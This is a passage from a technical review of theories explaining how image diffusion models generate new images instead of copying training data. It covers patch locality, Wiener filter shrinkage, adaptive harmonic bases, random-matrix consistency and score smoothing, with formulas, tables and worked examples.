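| ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
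| ResNet | CelebA | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| UNet | MNIST | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| UNet | FashionMNIST | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| UNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| UNet | CelebA | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

The better of the two local formulas explains about 90% or more of the variation in every row. The exact denoiser reaches an r² of 0.80 on FashionMNIST with the UNet, even though it only reproduces training images. Pictures of clothing are centred on a plain background, so two different items can have similar pixel values, and a high r² on this dataset is weak evidence by itself. CIFAR-10 images vary much more, and the improvement over the exact denoiser is largest there.

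The table also shows the effect of each constraint. For the ResNet on CIFAR-10, locality raises r² from 0.42 to 0.90, and equivariance adds another 0.05. Equivariance adds 0.12 for the ResNet on MNIST. For the UNets it adds at most 0.03, and on CelebA it makes the prediction worse.

The number of sampling steps affects these figures. The formulas took 20 steps, while the networks took 150. When the networks also took 20, the best r² fell from 0.90 to 0.82 for the CIFAR-10 UNet and from 0.90 to 0.81 for the CelebA UNet, but stayed at 0.94 for the MNIST ResNet. Kamb and Ganguli report that nobody has explained why agreement is better when the step counts differ.

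They also tested the border correction by training ResNets with wrap-around edges and comparing them with the uncorrected formula. The median r² was 0.94 on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 on MNIST, where the exact denoiser reached only 0.15. Without visible borders, both the network and the formula produced texture-like patterns of strokes instead of well-placed digits. Borders therefore seem to help a convolutional network position an object, at least on MNIST.

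### Three-legged trousers and CelebA faces

Image generators are known for giving people too many fingers or limbs. The networks trained on FashionMNIST made similar mistakes, including trousers with three legs, tops with three arms and shoes with two toes. Kamb and Ganguli found that the equivariant local formula often made the same mistake as the network when both started from the same noise. This is a demanding test of the theory because they set only the patch sizes and did not fit the formula to any feature of clothing.

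The theory attributes the extra legs to small patches late in generation. During roughly the last 30% of generation, the best-matching patches are less than about five pixels wide. A patch of that size can contain part of a trouser leg, but not enough of the garment to show how many legs it already has. Two distant areas can each develop into a plausible leg, and nothing in the formula removes the extra one. This independence between distant areas also allows new combinations to form in these models. It is less certain that it explains the extra fingers in images from large commercial generators, because self-attention usually links distant areas in those networks.

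On CelebA faces, adding equivariance to the local formula worsens its predictions for the UNet, lowering the median r² from 0.90 to 0.85, but improves them for the ResNet, raising it from 0.90 to 0.96. The UNet also produces more orderly faces than the ResNet, with features in more consistent places.

Kamb and Ganguli attribute the difference to how much information each network has about a pixel's position. Near the centre of the image, the ResNet's 17 × 17 area does not reach the border, so its input contains no information about where a pixel lies. The UNet's area covers the whole image, including the borders, so every pixel's position can be determined from its input. This is useful for CelebA, where eyes and mouths appear in nearly the same places in every photograph. On the other three datasets, position is less informative and the UNet does not appear to use it.

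The explanation fits the architectures, but Kamb and Ganguli arrived at it after seeing which formula matched better. The theory did not predict that the UNet would break equivariance on one dataset but not the others.

### Four architectures with the same errors

Kamb and Ganguli's derivation does not cover self-attention, and the agreement between their theory's predictions and the network's outputs fell to a median r² of 0.77 for a CIFAR-10 UNet that includes it. In concurrent work, *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2025) studied a wider range of networks. They started from the errors trained networks make rather than deriving a formula from one architecture.

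They compared the exact denoiser for CIFAR-10 with four trained networks, two UNets (DDPM++ and NCSN++) and two transformers (DiT and U-ViT). At each of 150 noise levels σ between 0.01 and 100, they made 10,000 noisy images from the training set and measured the squared difference between each network's output and the exact one. The difference was small at low and high noise and large mainly for σ between 0.3 and 10, most clearly around σ = 3. At that level, the networks' outputs looked much like one another and differed from the exact output in the same way.

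Above this range, at very high noise, the outputs agree because they are all close to the average training image. Below it, at very low noise, they agree if the input is a noisy training image, because a network can remove the faint noise and recover almost the same image as the exact denoiser without having stored it. When a network generates a new image, its input at low noise is not a noisy training image, and the exact denoiser would replace it with a training image.

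Because the four networks make the same errors, Niedoba and colleagues rule out random training failures and look for a bias the networks share. They compute how strongly each output pixel of DDPM++ responds to each input pixel, averaging the size of the gradient over 1,000 noisy images at each noise level. Half of the total response comes from a 3 × 3 square around the output pixel at σ = 0.03, and from a 13 × 13 square at σ = 30. At every noise level, a 15 × 15 square contains more than half of the response, although it covers only 22% of the image. NCSN++ and DiT follow the same trend.

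DiT is the most surprising of these cases because nothing in a transformer's design forces it to be local. In their 2026 paper, Niedoba and colleagues also note that attention layers make transformers, and the UNets that include such layers, non-equivariant. Strict equivariance therefore cannot explain why all these networks behave alike. Locality still might, but in transformers it would have to come from something other than convolutional filters.

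### Building an image from overlapping patches

The exact denoiser depends on every pixel of the input, yet local networks match it closely at most noise levels. Niedoba and colleagues propose that the networks carry out local calculations that happen to give the right answer most of the time. At low noise, a small patch is enough to identify the training image it came from, so a patch-based calculation and the exact one give the same result. At high noise, the source can't be identified even from the full image, and both calculations average over the whole dataset. The two calculations differ at intermediate noise levels, where identifying the source requires more than a patch.

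Measurements supported this idea. For noisy training images with σ below 1, averages calculated from relatively small patches matched the corresponding parts of the exact denoiser's output. For partly generated images, patch averages predicted the DDPM++ network's output better than the exact denoiser did at all noise levels below σ = 3, and 3 × 3 patches worked especially well below σ = 0.3.

Niedoba and colleagues then combined the patches into a complete analytic denoiser, the patch set posterior composite:

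D(x, σ)[p] = average over all patches C that contain p of Σᵢ wᵢ(C) · yᵢ[p]

The weights wᵢ(C) come from comparing the noisy patch C with the patch in the same position in each training image. Each patch supplies an estimate for all its pixels, rather than only its central pixel as in Kamb and Ganguli's formulas, and the denoiser averages the estimates where patches overlap. Patches never move to a new position, so this denoiser has locality without equivariance. Niedoba and colleagues found fixed positions particularly helpful on FFHQ, a set of aligned face photographs, which agrees with the result for the CelebA UNet.

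One version uses square patches. Another, PSPC-Flex, builds each irregular patch by adding input pixels in order of their influence on the network's output until the pixels account for a chosen share of the total gradient.

On CIFAR-10, FFHQ and the animal photographs of AFHQ, both versions had much lower squared error against DDPM++ than the exact denoiser did, and the flexible version was usually the best. Another trained network still predicted DDPM++ better than any formula did.

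The composite denoiser can also generate images. Niedoba and colleagues started it and the networks from the same 1,000 noise samples and compared the resulting images using the copy-detection measure that Zhang and colleagues used. The average similarity to the networks' images was 0.55 for PSPC-Flex, just below Zhang and colleagues' threshold of 0.6, and 0.34 for the exact denoiser.

The two methods' images were most alike in broad structure. From the same starting noise on FFHQ, for example, both produced a brown-haired person against a blue background. But the formula's images had visible artefacts, because small errors at intermediate noise levels grew as sampling continued. Niedoba and colleagues later compared CIFAR-10 samples with those of NCSN++, a trained network. The mean squared error was 0.042 for the flexible patches, 0.056 for the square ones, 0.179 for the exact denoiser and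 0.015 for DDPM++, another trained network. Using patches therefore closes much of the gap between the exact denoiser and trained networks, but a sizeable part remains.

### The patch size comes from the network

Both theories take a crucial quantity from the networks they are meant to explain. Kamb and Ganguli choose the patch size at each noise level so that their theory agrees with the trained network, and they acknowledge that they cannot predict it beforehand. Niedoba and colleagues also tune their square patches to the network, and they derive the shapes of their flexible patches from its gradients.

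Kamb and Ganguli select one patch width per sampling step and use the same widths for all 100 test images. These widths amount to about twenty numbers, which cannot encode the content of 100 images with up to 3,072 values each. The training data and the starting noise have to supply the rest, so the agreement on individual images is informative and the high r² values are not an artefact of fitting.

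Because its patch sizes are borrowed, the theory shows which images follow if a network is local to a given degree, but it does not explain why the network becomes that local. The UNet's architecture allows each output pixel to depend on the entire image. If every pixel's patch covered the whole image, the border-corrected formula would become the exact denoiser, which copies training images. The ResNet could use 17 × 17 patches to the end but narrows to 3 × 3. In both networks, then, most of the locality that the theory relies on develops during training and is not imposed by the architecture.

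Kamb and Ganguli suggest an answer, which they have not tested. As the noise falls, the noisy training data separate into more and more distinct clusters, and a network needs more parameters to represent them all. Smaller patches delay this separation because they have fewer dimensions in which two examples can differ. A network may therefore settle on the largest patches that still let it represent the best local denoiser efficiently.

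The patch size can also be chosen without measuring a network. *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers* (2026) applies the equivariant local formula to noisy photographs of faces and measures how well it recovers the clean originals. On photographs outside the training set, small patches work better at low noise and large patches at high noise, the same pattern Kamb and Ganguli measured in their networks. A network that learned to denoise unseen images well could therefore come to use smaller patches as the noise falls, whatever its architecture. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* attributes locality to the images themselves.

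## The view that denoisers shrink noise along the main directions of the data

Another explanation of novelty, besides locality, is that the network learns broad statistics of its training images, such as the average image and the way pixels vary together, and uses them to separate image from noise. This could also explain why networks trained on disjoint sets agree, since two large collections of face photographs have nearly the same broad statistics even if they share no photograph. The simplest version of this view is a formula called the Wiener filter.

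### The Wiener filter

Suppose the denoiser must be linear, so that each output pixel is a weighted sum of the input pixels plus a constant. The best such denoiser depends on the data only through the mean image μ and the covariance matrix C, which measures how strongly each pair of pixels varies together.

Every covariance matrix has perpendicular directions, called principal components, along which the data are uncorrelated. For images, each component k is a pattern uₖ, such as a gradual change from light to dark across the picture, and the data have variance λₖ along it. Any image is the mean image plus some amount of each pattern. In photographs, broad smooth patterns have the most variance and fine textures have little.

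Denoising is simpler after rotating the image into these coordinates. The noise has variance σ² in every direction, so the rotation does not change its distribution. Because the components are uncorrelated, a linear denoiser gains nothing by using one to estimate another, and it can treat each separately. Let a be the true amount of a component, measured from the mean, and n the noise in it. If the denoiser multiplies the noisy amount by c, its expected squared error is

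E(c(a + n) − a)² = (1 − c)²λ + c²σ²

The first term is the signal that the denoiser removes, and the second is the noise that it lets through. Setting the derivative to zero gives c = λ/(λ + σ²). The full filter subtracts the mean, rotates to the principal components, multiplies each by its own factor, rotates back and adds the mean:

D(x, σ) = μ + Σₖ λₖ/(λₖ + σ²) · (uₖ · (x − μ)) uₖ

At σ = 1, the filter keeps 80% of a component with variance 4 but only about 1% of one with variance 0.01. At σ = 0.1, it keeps 99.8% of the first and 50% of the second. The filter therefore removes fine patterns while the noise is strong and lets them through as the noise fades.

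*Understanding Generalizability of Diffusion Models Requires Rethinking the Hidden Gaussian Structure* (Li, Dai and Qu, 2024) proves that this is the best linear denoiser for any data with a finite mean and covariance, and that gradient descent on a linear network reaches it. If the data are Gaussian, no nonlinear denoiser does better.

### Why its images are new but blurred

With this denoiser, the sampling equation splits into a separate equation for each component. Let z be the amount of one component in x − μ, and σ₀ the starting noise level. Then

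dz/dσ = zσ/(λ + σ²), which gives z(0) = z(σ₀) · √(λ/(λ + σ₀²))

The starting noise has standard deviation σ₀ in every direction, so when σ₀ is large, the final amount has a variance very close to λ. For example, if σ₀ = 80, an amount of 80 in a component of variance 4 shrinks to about 2, so one standard deviation of noise becomes one standard deviation of data. The generated images follow a Gaussian distribution with the mean and covariance of the training set.

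The earlier dataset of two one-pixel images, +1 and −1, shows how the Wiener filter differs from copying. The dataset has mean 0 and variance 1, so the filter returns x/(1 + σ²). For x = 0.3 at σ = 2, this is 0.060, close to the exact denoiser's 0.075. For the same x at σ = 0.2, the filter returns 0.288 and the exact denoiser returns 1.000. Starting from 0.3 at σ = 2, sampling with the exact denoiser ends on the training example +1. Sampling with the Wiener filter ends at 0.13, which is not in the training set.

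Images generated this way look blurred because their fine patterns don't line up to form sharp edges. The Gaussian distribution has the right average amount of each pattern, but the amounts vary independently, so fine detail spreads thinly over the image instead of gathering at edges.

The solution also explains why outlines appear before details. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models* (Wang and Vastola, 2024) shows that the denoiser's estimate of a component changes fastest when the noise variance is about equal to the component's variance. Broad patterns have the largest variances, so they settle first. The estimate of the component with the largest variance changes fastest at about the noise level where Biroli and colleagues place speciation.

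### Agreement with networks at high noise

A well-trained network should match the Wiener filter when the noise is very strong, because the exact denoiser does. If σ is much larger than the spread of the data, the posterior weights are nearly equal, and to first order

wᵢ ≈ (1/N)(1 + (x − μ)·(yᵢ − μ)/σ²)

Averaging the training examples with these weights gives μ + C(x − μ)/σ². The Wiener filter reduces to the same expression when σ² is much larger than every λₖ.

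Wang and Vastola found that the agreement extends to much lower noise than this argument guarantees. They compared the scores given by several formulas with those of three networks from Karras and colleagues, trained on CIFAR-10, FFHQ and AFHQ. At noise levels above σ = 1.08, the Gaussian score, which the Wiener filter implies, accounted for more than 99% of the network's score, measured by squared length. At low noise, it was also closer than the exact score to the network's score.

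The 99% figure overstates the agreement. The score is (D − x)/σ², and the term −x, which is the same for every denoiser, dominates when x is mostly noise. At σ = 1.08, the two denoisers' outputs can still differ by roughly 0.1 per pixel within the remaining 1%, which is a fifth of the images' standard deviation of 0.5. Wang and Vastola also tested on pure noise instead of noisy images.

Their sampling experiments are more convincing. From the same starting noise, the Gaussian path stayed close to the network's path until about σ = 1.9 on CIFAR-10 and σ = 4.4 on the other two datasets. The exact denoiser's path moved away from the network's earlier, at around σ = 15, and further. The finished Gaussian images had much the same colours, backgrounds, layout and shading as the network's images, but different edges and textures.

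Wang and Vastola then replaced the network with the formula for the first part of generation. On CIFAR-10, they used the formula to jump directly from σ = 80 to σ = 12.9 and used the network only from there. This reduced the number of network evaluations from 35 to 25, and the Fréchet inception distance (lower is better) changed from 1.96 to 1.93. At high noise, the mean and covariance are therefore enough to replace the network without a meaningful loss of image quality.

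A single Gaussian is too simple to match the network at low noise. Wang and Vastola divided the training images into clusters, fitted a Gaussian to each, and computed the score of the mixture. One cluster gives the Wiener filter, and one cluster per image, with no spread, gives the exact denoiser. On CIFAR-10 at small noise levels, the match with the network improved up to about 100 clusters and then got worse, though even the best mixtures were far from a perfect match. The network appears to have learned a coarse description of the training set, more detailed than a single Gaussian but much less detailed than a list of all 50,000 images.

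### The gap at intermediate noise

Li, Dai and Qu measured the difference between the denoisers' outputs directly, using noisy photographs as inputs. They found three ranges:

| Noise level σ | Network compared with Wiener filter | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 80 | Differ by less than 0.05 per pixel | Both are close to the exact denoiser |
| 0.1 to 20 | Differ substantially | The network is strongly nonlinear |
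| 0.002 to 0.1 | Differ by less than 0.05 per pixel | Both return the input almost unchanged |

Li, Dai and Qu point out that the agreement in the last row is not evidence that the network uses the covariance, because almost any sensible denoiser barely changes a nearly clean image. The middle range of noise levels matters most because most of the recognisable content forms there. In this range, the Wiener filter is still closer to the network than the exact denoiser is, but neither matches it closely.

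Li, Dai and Qu also trained a linear model to imitate the network at ten noise levels, and the result was almost identical to the Wiener filter. They take this as a sign that networks are biased towards the Gaussian structure of the data. However, the Wiener filter is the best linear imitation of any optimal denoiser, even a highly nonlinear one. An optimal denoiser outputs the posterior mean, and a linear model's expected squared error against the clean images equals its error against that mean plus a constant, so the same linear model minimises both.

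Changes in the direct gap are better evidence. Li, Dai and Qu trained the same network on datasets of 68 to 70,000 face photographs. In the intermediate range, its outputs moved closer to the Wiener filter as the dataset grew and the network stopped copying. With only 1,094 photographs, the network approached the filter until about training epoch 841, when its images strongly resembled the filter's, and then moved away as it began to copy. Wang and Vastola saw a similar pattern at noise levels of 1.5 and below, where networks first approached the Gaussian score and later moved slightly away from it. Networks therefore seem to learn the covariance before finer structure, including the individual images.

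### Shrinkage that adapts to each image

The Wiener filter uses the same patterns and shrinkage factors for every image at a given noise level. Kadkhodaie and colleagues argue that trained networks also work by shrinkage, but with different patterns for each image.

They studied the network's Jacobian, a table of how strongly every output pixel responds to every input pixel. Each row is the sensitivity field of one output pixel. For the Wiener filter, the Jacobian is the same at every input. Its eigenvectors, the directions that it only stretches or shrinks, are the principal components, and its eigenvalues are the factors λₖ/(λₖ + σ²). A network's Jacobian changes with the input. Kadkhodaie and colleagues removed all additive constants from their networks, which makes the output exactly equal to the Jacobian times the input:

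D(x) = Σₖ sₖ(x) · (eₖ(x) · x) eₖ(x)

The formula again rotates the noisy image, shrinks it along each pattern and rotates it back, but the patterns eₖ and the factors sₖ now depend on the image itself. It treats the Jacobian as symmetric, which is approximately true of these networks.

For an optimal denoiser, the Jacobian at a noisy image x equals the covariance of the clean images compatible with x, divided by the noise variance σ². The denoiser therefore keeps the directions in which plausible clean images differ and suppresses the rest. Its average squared error is σ² times the average sum of the factors by which it scales each direction, so it denoises well only if a few directions with large factors are enough to describe the image.

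In a network trained on 100,000 faces, the patterns were waves that ran along the contours of the face and filled its smooth regions. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call them geometry-adaptive harmonic bases. These patterns can change sharply across a contour while varying slowly along it, so the network can remove noise without blurring the edge. The Wiener filter cannot do this because its patterns do not depend on where the edges are.

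Kadkhodaie and colleagues then tested whether the network is biased toward such patterns or merely learns them from faces. They first made synthetic images of smooth regions separated by smooth contours. Mathematicians already knew that patterns of this kind are nearly optimal for such images. The best possible squared error falls in proportion to σ^(2α/(α+1)) as the noise level σ decreases, where α measures the smoothness. Networks trained on 100,000 of these images closely matched this rate.

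They also chose data for which these patterns are unsuitable:

- **Disks.** Five numbers describe each image: two for position, one for size and two for brightness. At low noise, the best denoiser keeps five directions and has an error of about 5σ². The network found all five but also kept unnecessary waves along the edge and in the background. It kept more of them as the noise fell, so its error decreased too slowly.
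- **One face at different brightnesses.** A single direction is enough, but the network again kept extra waves.
- **Shuffled faces.** Kadkhodaie and colleagues rearranged the pixels of 100,000 faces, using the same random rearrangement for every image. An optimal denoiser would do exactly as well as before, but the network did much worse.

The shuffled faces also test the Gaussian account. Rearranging the pixels only reorders the entries of the covariance matrix, so a Wiener filter would perform equally well on the original and shuffled faces. The network's poor results on the shuffled faces show that it relies on the spatial arrangement of pixels as well as their covariance.

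Li, Dai and Qu object that most diffusion networks contain additive constants, so two networks with the same Jacobian can still give different outputs. They also found the adaptive waves only between about σ = 0.1 and σ = 10. At higher noise, the leading patterns were the principal components of the dataset, and at lower noise they had no clear form. The waves may also depend on the architecture. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) supports the idea for convolutional UNets but reports that diffusion transformers do not seem to favour such patterns. Since UNets and transformers can generate nearly the same images from the same noise, harmonic patterns are unlikely to fully explain their agreement.

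### Why separately trained networks agree

In their experiment with disjoint sets of faces, Kadkhodaie and colleagues first removed near-duplicates, so that the two sets would not share almost identical photographs. With 100,000 faces in each set, the denoising error was essentially the same on training photographs and unseen ones. Two copies of a smaller convolutional network produced nearly identical images after each was trained on its own set of only 20,000 bedroom photographs, each 32 pixels wide.

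The covariance partly explains this agreement because it takes few images to estimate. Li, Dai and Qu computed one Wiener filter from 1,094 faces and another from 35,000, and the two generated nearly identical images. Networks trained on disjoint sets of 35,000 faces produced images close to those of the corresponding filters.

Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, work out how much two such filters should differ. Random matrix theory describes large tables of numbers computed from random samples, such as a covariance matrix estimated from N images. Averaged over possible training sets, a filter estimated from N images behaves like the population's Wiener filter at a higher noise variance κ, which solves

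κ − σ² = (κ/N) Σₖ λₖ/(λₖ + κ)

If every component has variance 1, σ is 1, and there are as many images as pixels, then κ is about 1.62, and the filter keeps 38% of each component on average instead of the correct 50%. With ten times as many images, it keeps 49%. In real photographs the variances are unequal, and the error is greatest for low-variance components at low noise. A model trained on a small dataset should therefore produce images that are too smooth and too close to the average. Two models should also need more data to produce matching fine details than to produce a matching broad layout.

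Wang and colleagues tested these predictions on UNets and diffusion transformers trained on disjoint sets of 300 to 30,000 images. With 1,000 or fewer images, the networks mostly copied their training images, which a linear theory cannot describe. With 3,000, they generated new faces that were smoother and more average than real ones, as predicted. By about 30,000, the generated faces had regained the missing variation.

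In another experiment, they sorted faces along the second principal component and trained networks on the two extremes. These networks agreed with each other much less than networks trained on random subsets of the same size. This supports the idea that agreement requires a shared mean and covariance, although the two sets of faces must also have differed in other ways.

The theory is less successful at predicting which starting noises will lead the networks to produce different images. With 30,000 faces per set, the rank correlation between predicted and observed differences was 0.33 over 1,000 starting noises. Any correlation is notable because the prediction used only the covariance and the dataset size, but most of the variation remains unexplained. The networks also differed much more than the theory predicted.

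Wang and colleagues also suggest why older generators do not show this consistency. In a generative adversarial network or a variational autoencoder, one can rotate the starting noise and adjust the network to compensate without changing the distribution of images. Two trained models may therefore turn the same noise into different images. In a diffusion model, the data distribution fixes the score at every point, so this kind of adjustment is not possible.

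### What the mean and covariance leave out

A Gaussian distribution has a single peak, at the mean. If two different images are equally probable under it, their average is more probable than either. This is reasonable for broad lighting but wrong for distinct objects, since a blend of a horse and a ship is not a likely photograph. A Gaussian also makes any departure from the mean as likely as its opposite, so it cannot represent a feature that is usually absent and occasionally strong, such as an edge at a particular place.

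Aligned face photographs suit the Gaussian account unusually well because their average is already a recognisable face. Li, Dai and Qu found that the Wiener filter's images fell especially far short of the network's on CIFAR-10, which contains ten kinds of object in varied positions. They conclude that Gaussian structure explains only part of generalisation. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026), which also analyses linear models, notes that good generators capture relationships among pixels that a covariance matrix cannot express.

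The Gaussian account also cannot explain why networks trained on small datasets reproduce individual training images, because a linear denoiser cannot do this. Li, Dai and Qu leave open why gradient descent brings a nonlinear network close to the Wiener filter even though the exact denoiser would have a lower training loss.

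## The view that networks learn a smoothed score

The Wiener filter uses only the mean and covariance of the training set. A milder change to the exact score keeps every training example but smooths the score, so that it varies gradually from point to point. Several groups propose that networks learn a smoothed score, and that the smoothing causes new samples to fall between training examples.

### Blurring without training

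Scarvelis, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Solomon (2023), in *Closed-Form Diffusion Models*, applied the blur by hand instead of waiting for a network to produce it. Their sampler follows the straight paths of flow matching, but the idea is the same in terms of noise levels. The smoothed score at x is the average of the exact score over random points near x:

s̃(x, σ) = E[score(x + wε, σ)], with ε ~ N(0, I)

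The number w sets the width of the blur. Tweedie's formula shows what it does. The exact score at x + wε is (D(x + wε, σ) − x − wε)/σ², and the average of ε is zero, so

s̃(x, σ) = (D̃(x, σ) − x)/σ², with D̃(x, σ) = E[D(x + wε, σ)]

Blurring the score is therefore the same as blurring the denoiser. At very low noise, the exact denoiser returns the nearest training example, so the blurred one returns a weighted average of examples, where each example's weight is the probability that it is nearest to the randomly shifted point x + wε. If x is so close to one example that no likely shift changes the nearest neighbour, that example gets all the weight and the sampler still copies it. Elsewhere, several examples share the weight. Scarvelis and colleagues prove that their method's samples end at averages of training points.

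They tested the method on a two-dimensional checkerboard pattern, on butterfly photographs as raw pixels, and on CelebA faces in a latent space. A separately trained network, an autoencoder, compresses images into the short codes that make up this space and can rebuild the images from them. The sampler itself needed no training, and it produced samples that were not in the dataset.

### Two points and a window

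The dataset of two one-pixel images, +1 and −1, shows how much depends on the width of the blur. At very low noise its exact denoiser is a step, returning −1 for negative inputs and +1 for positive ones. Suppose the blur is a plain average over a window from x − w to x + w. If |x| is less than w, a share (w + x)/2w of the window is positive and the rest is negative, so

D̃(x) = x/w for |x| < w, and ±1 otherwise

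Within the window's reach, the sampling equation becomes dx/dσ = (1 − 1/w) · x/σ, so x is proportional to σ^(1 − 1/w). The table shows the positions of a sample that starts at x = 0.3 when σ = 0.2.

| Noise level σ | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 0.1 | 0.583 | 0.300 | 0.212 |
| 0.02 | 0.917 | 0.300 | 0.095 |
| 0.002 | 0.992 | 0.300 | 0.030 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |

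With w = 0.5, each sample still moves to a training point, but more slowly than under the exact denoiser. With w = 1, every sample between −1 and +1 stays where it is, so the samples remain spread along the segment. With w = 2, every sample moves to the midpoint, so the model generates only the average of the two training images.

A fixed window gives a spread of samples only if it reaches exactly half the distance between the points. In practice the requirement is less strict, because samplers stop at a small positive noise level. With w = 0.9, a sample's distance from the midpoint grows by a factor of only 1.7 while σ falls a hundredfold, so many samples would still lie between the points when the sampler stopped.

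### Why a network might learn the blur

Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, starts from the same two points and asks what a regularised network would learn. Regularisation is any pressure towards simpler functions, such as weight decay, which keeps a network's parameters small. Earlier work had shown that for a network with one input and one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged), keeping the weights small amounts to limiting the total bend of the learned function f, defined as the integral of |f″|.

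Chen therefore looks for the function with the least bend among those whose loss is below a tolerance η. The loss is the average squared error in the score, multiplied by σ². The solution Chen proposes is the exact score's step form averaged over a window that widens as the noise falls:

w = 1 − κσ

The main theorem holds for η below 0.015 and sufficiently low noise. If κ is large enough for the given η, this smoothed score meets the tolerance, and its bend is at most 1 + 8√η times the smallest possible. For η = 0.01 the factor is 1.8, so the theorem does not rule out noticeably smoother functions that also meet the tolerance. The theorem is about the best functions under a bend penalty, but it does not prove that training finds them.

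A sample within this window's range ends at x/(1 − κσ), where x is the sample's position and σ is the noise level when the smoothed score begins to apply. For κ = 1.2 and σ = 0.2, a sample at 0.3 ends at about 0.39. The window's width approaches the critical width as the noise vanishes, so the samples stay spread out without fine-tuning.

Most samples still become copies of training points, however. Suppose the smoothed score takes over at a low noise level, when the samples look like slightly noisy training points. A sample near +1 ends exactly on +1 unless the noise has moved it inwards by more than κσ. The theorem's condition on η requires κ to be above about 1.9, and noise moves a sample that far inwards only about 3% of the time, so the other 97% end on training points. Any score that is nearly right around the training points must return most of their noisy versions to those points.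 The theorem therefore explains why some samples are not copies, but not why nearly all of them are new.

The loss does little to prevent blurring in the gap. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* points out that at low noise, training almost never samples the regions between training examples. In the two-point case at σ = 0.2, fewer than 1% of noisy inputs fall within 0.5 of the midpoint. A network can be badly wrong there without increasing the loss much, so its output depends on its bias toward smooth functions.

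Chen also places the two points on a line in a space of many dimensions. In every direction perpendicular to the line, the exact score is −x/σ², which is linear, so smoothing leaves it unchanged. The perpendicular coordinates therefore shrink to zero with the noise, and the samples spread out only along the line. Stopping the exact sampler early instead leaves noise in every direction. Chen extends the results to any number of evenly spaced points on a line.

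The experiments use small networks with two or three layers, none of which generated images. With two points and a fixed noise level, stronger weight decay produced scores that matched smoothing over wider windows. With four points on a line in the plane, a trained network's samples were much closer to those from the smoothed score than to those from the exact one. Chen then trained networks without weight decay on 4, 8 or 16 points around a circle, and the samples filled the straight edges between neighbouring points, forming a polygon. Networks trained on points from a curved surface in 20 dimensions also generated new points along it. Weight decay is therefore not essential for smoothing, perhaps because gradient descent itself tends to produce smooth functions, especially at large learning rates.

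### Why the blur follows a surface

The polygon's sides cut across the circle instead of following it. Farghly, Potaptchik and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis*, study when smoothing follows a curved surface. If the smoothing is the same everywhere, it commutes with taking the gradient that defines the score, so smoothing the score is the same as smoothing the log density.

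Smoothing the log-density is very different from smoothing the density itself, which is what a classical kernel density estimate does. Smoothing the density amounts to adding noise to training examples, which pushes samples off the surface in every direction. Where the density is close to zero, its logarithm is hugely negative. Near the edge of the data, an average of the log-density includes some of these values and is therefore hugely negative too, so the resulting density stays close to zero there.

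On a flat surface, the argument is exact. Let h be the distance of x from the surface, and split each squared distance ‖x − yᵢ‖² into a part along the surface and h². The second part is the same for every training example, so it comes out of the sum:

log p(x; σ) = log Σᵢ exp(−(distance to yᵢ along the surface)²/2σ²) − h²/2σ² + constant

Averaging h² over shifts with mean zero only adds a constant, so the blur has no effect perpendicular to the surface. It acts only along the surface, even though the blur is the same in every direction and does not depend on where the surface lies.

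For curved surfaces, Farghly and colleagues prove an approximate version. They assume that the population lies on a smooth, bounded surface of m dimensions and has a positive density everywhere on it. The surface must also not bend too sharply. They measure this by its reach τ, the largest distance within which every point has a unique nearest point on the surface. For a circle, τ is the radius. With many training examples and little remaining noise, the ordinary blur gives nearly the same distribution as an ideal blur that acts only along the surface. The divergence between the two distributions is at most about K(m + 1)/τ, ignoring logarithmic factors, where K is the typical change in distance from the surface that the ordinary blur causes.

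The theorem also requires that no shift change the distance from the surface by more than τ/96. For a Gaussian blur, K is about w times the square root of the number of directions that leave the surface. If 32-by-32-pixel colour images lay on a 20-dimensional surface, K would be about 55w, and even a typical shift would satisfy the condition only if w were below τ/5,300. The guarantee therefore covers only very slight blurs of raw images.

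The theorem describes the smoothed density at one final noise level, but an actual sampler reaches that density only if it takes enough corrective steps at that level. *Training-Free Generative Sampling via Moment-Matched Score Smoothing* (2026) likewise notes that the reverse process generally does not produce the smoothed density.

The amount of smoothing also affects which shape the samples follow. For training points on a wavy circle, Farghly and colleagues found that slight smoothing preserved the waves, more smoothing produced a plain circle, and still more drew all the samples to the centre. When the training points lay on a plain circle, increasing the smoothing first improved the fit to the population and then worsened it.

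Marion and Wu classify this work among explanations in which the training loss itself favours generalisation. The loss determines that any blur acts on the log density, but its exact minimiser is the unsmoothed score, so the blur must come from the architecture or the training procedure.

### Ridges between training examples

He, Qiu and Tao (2026), in *Diffusion Model's Generalization Can Be Characterized by Inductive Biases*, ask, without assuming any particular blur, where samples go when a network makes some error in the exact score. Their answer uses ridges of the log density of the noisy training set. The log density falls steeply to the sides of a ridge, and a point on the ridge is the highest point in those sideways directions. It need not be a peak, because the log density may still rise along the ridge towards a training example.

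Their theorems assume only that the training examples are distinct and bounded. If the network's overall error is small, a sample first comes close to the ridge with high probability. Its final distance from the ridge is then bounded by the error accumulated across the ridge, plus a term that goes to zero with the final noise. Its final distance along the ridge from a nearby training example has a similar bound, which depends on the error along the ridge instead. A network that is accurate across the ridge but inaccurate along it can therefore generate new samples on the ridge. Chen's smoothed score is of this kind, since it leaves the perpendicular directions unchanged.

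For two training points, the ridge is the line through them. For four points at the corners of a square, generated samples gathered along the edges. For points at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 5), the ridge was visibly bent and the samples followed it, so new samples need not lie on straight lines between training examples. When He and colleagues gave low noise levels more weight in the loss, samples moved towards the training points, and when they gave them less, samples spread out along the line.

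He and colleagues also trained a network on the digits 4 and 8, compressed to 32 numbers per image. Over 200 sampling paths, the average distance to the ridge fell for about 900 steps and then levelled off at a small value, while movement along the ridge was slower. This supports the geometric picture for a trained network. But the ridge comes from the training set rather than the population, so a new sample can lie close to it without being a good one.

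### Averages that look like ghosts

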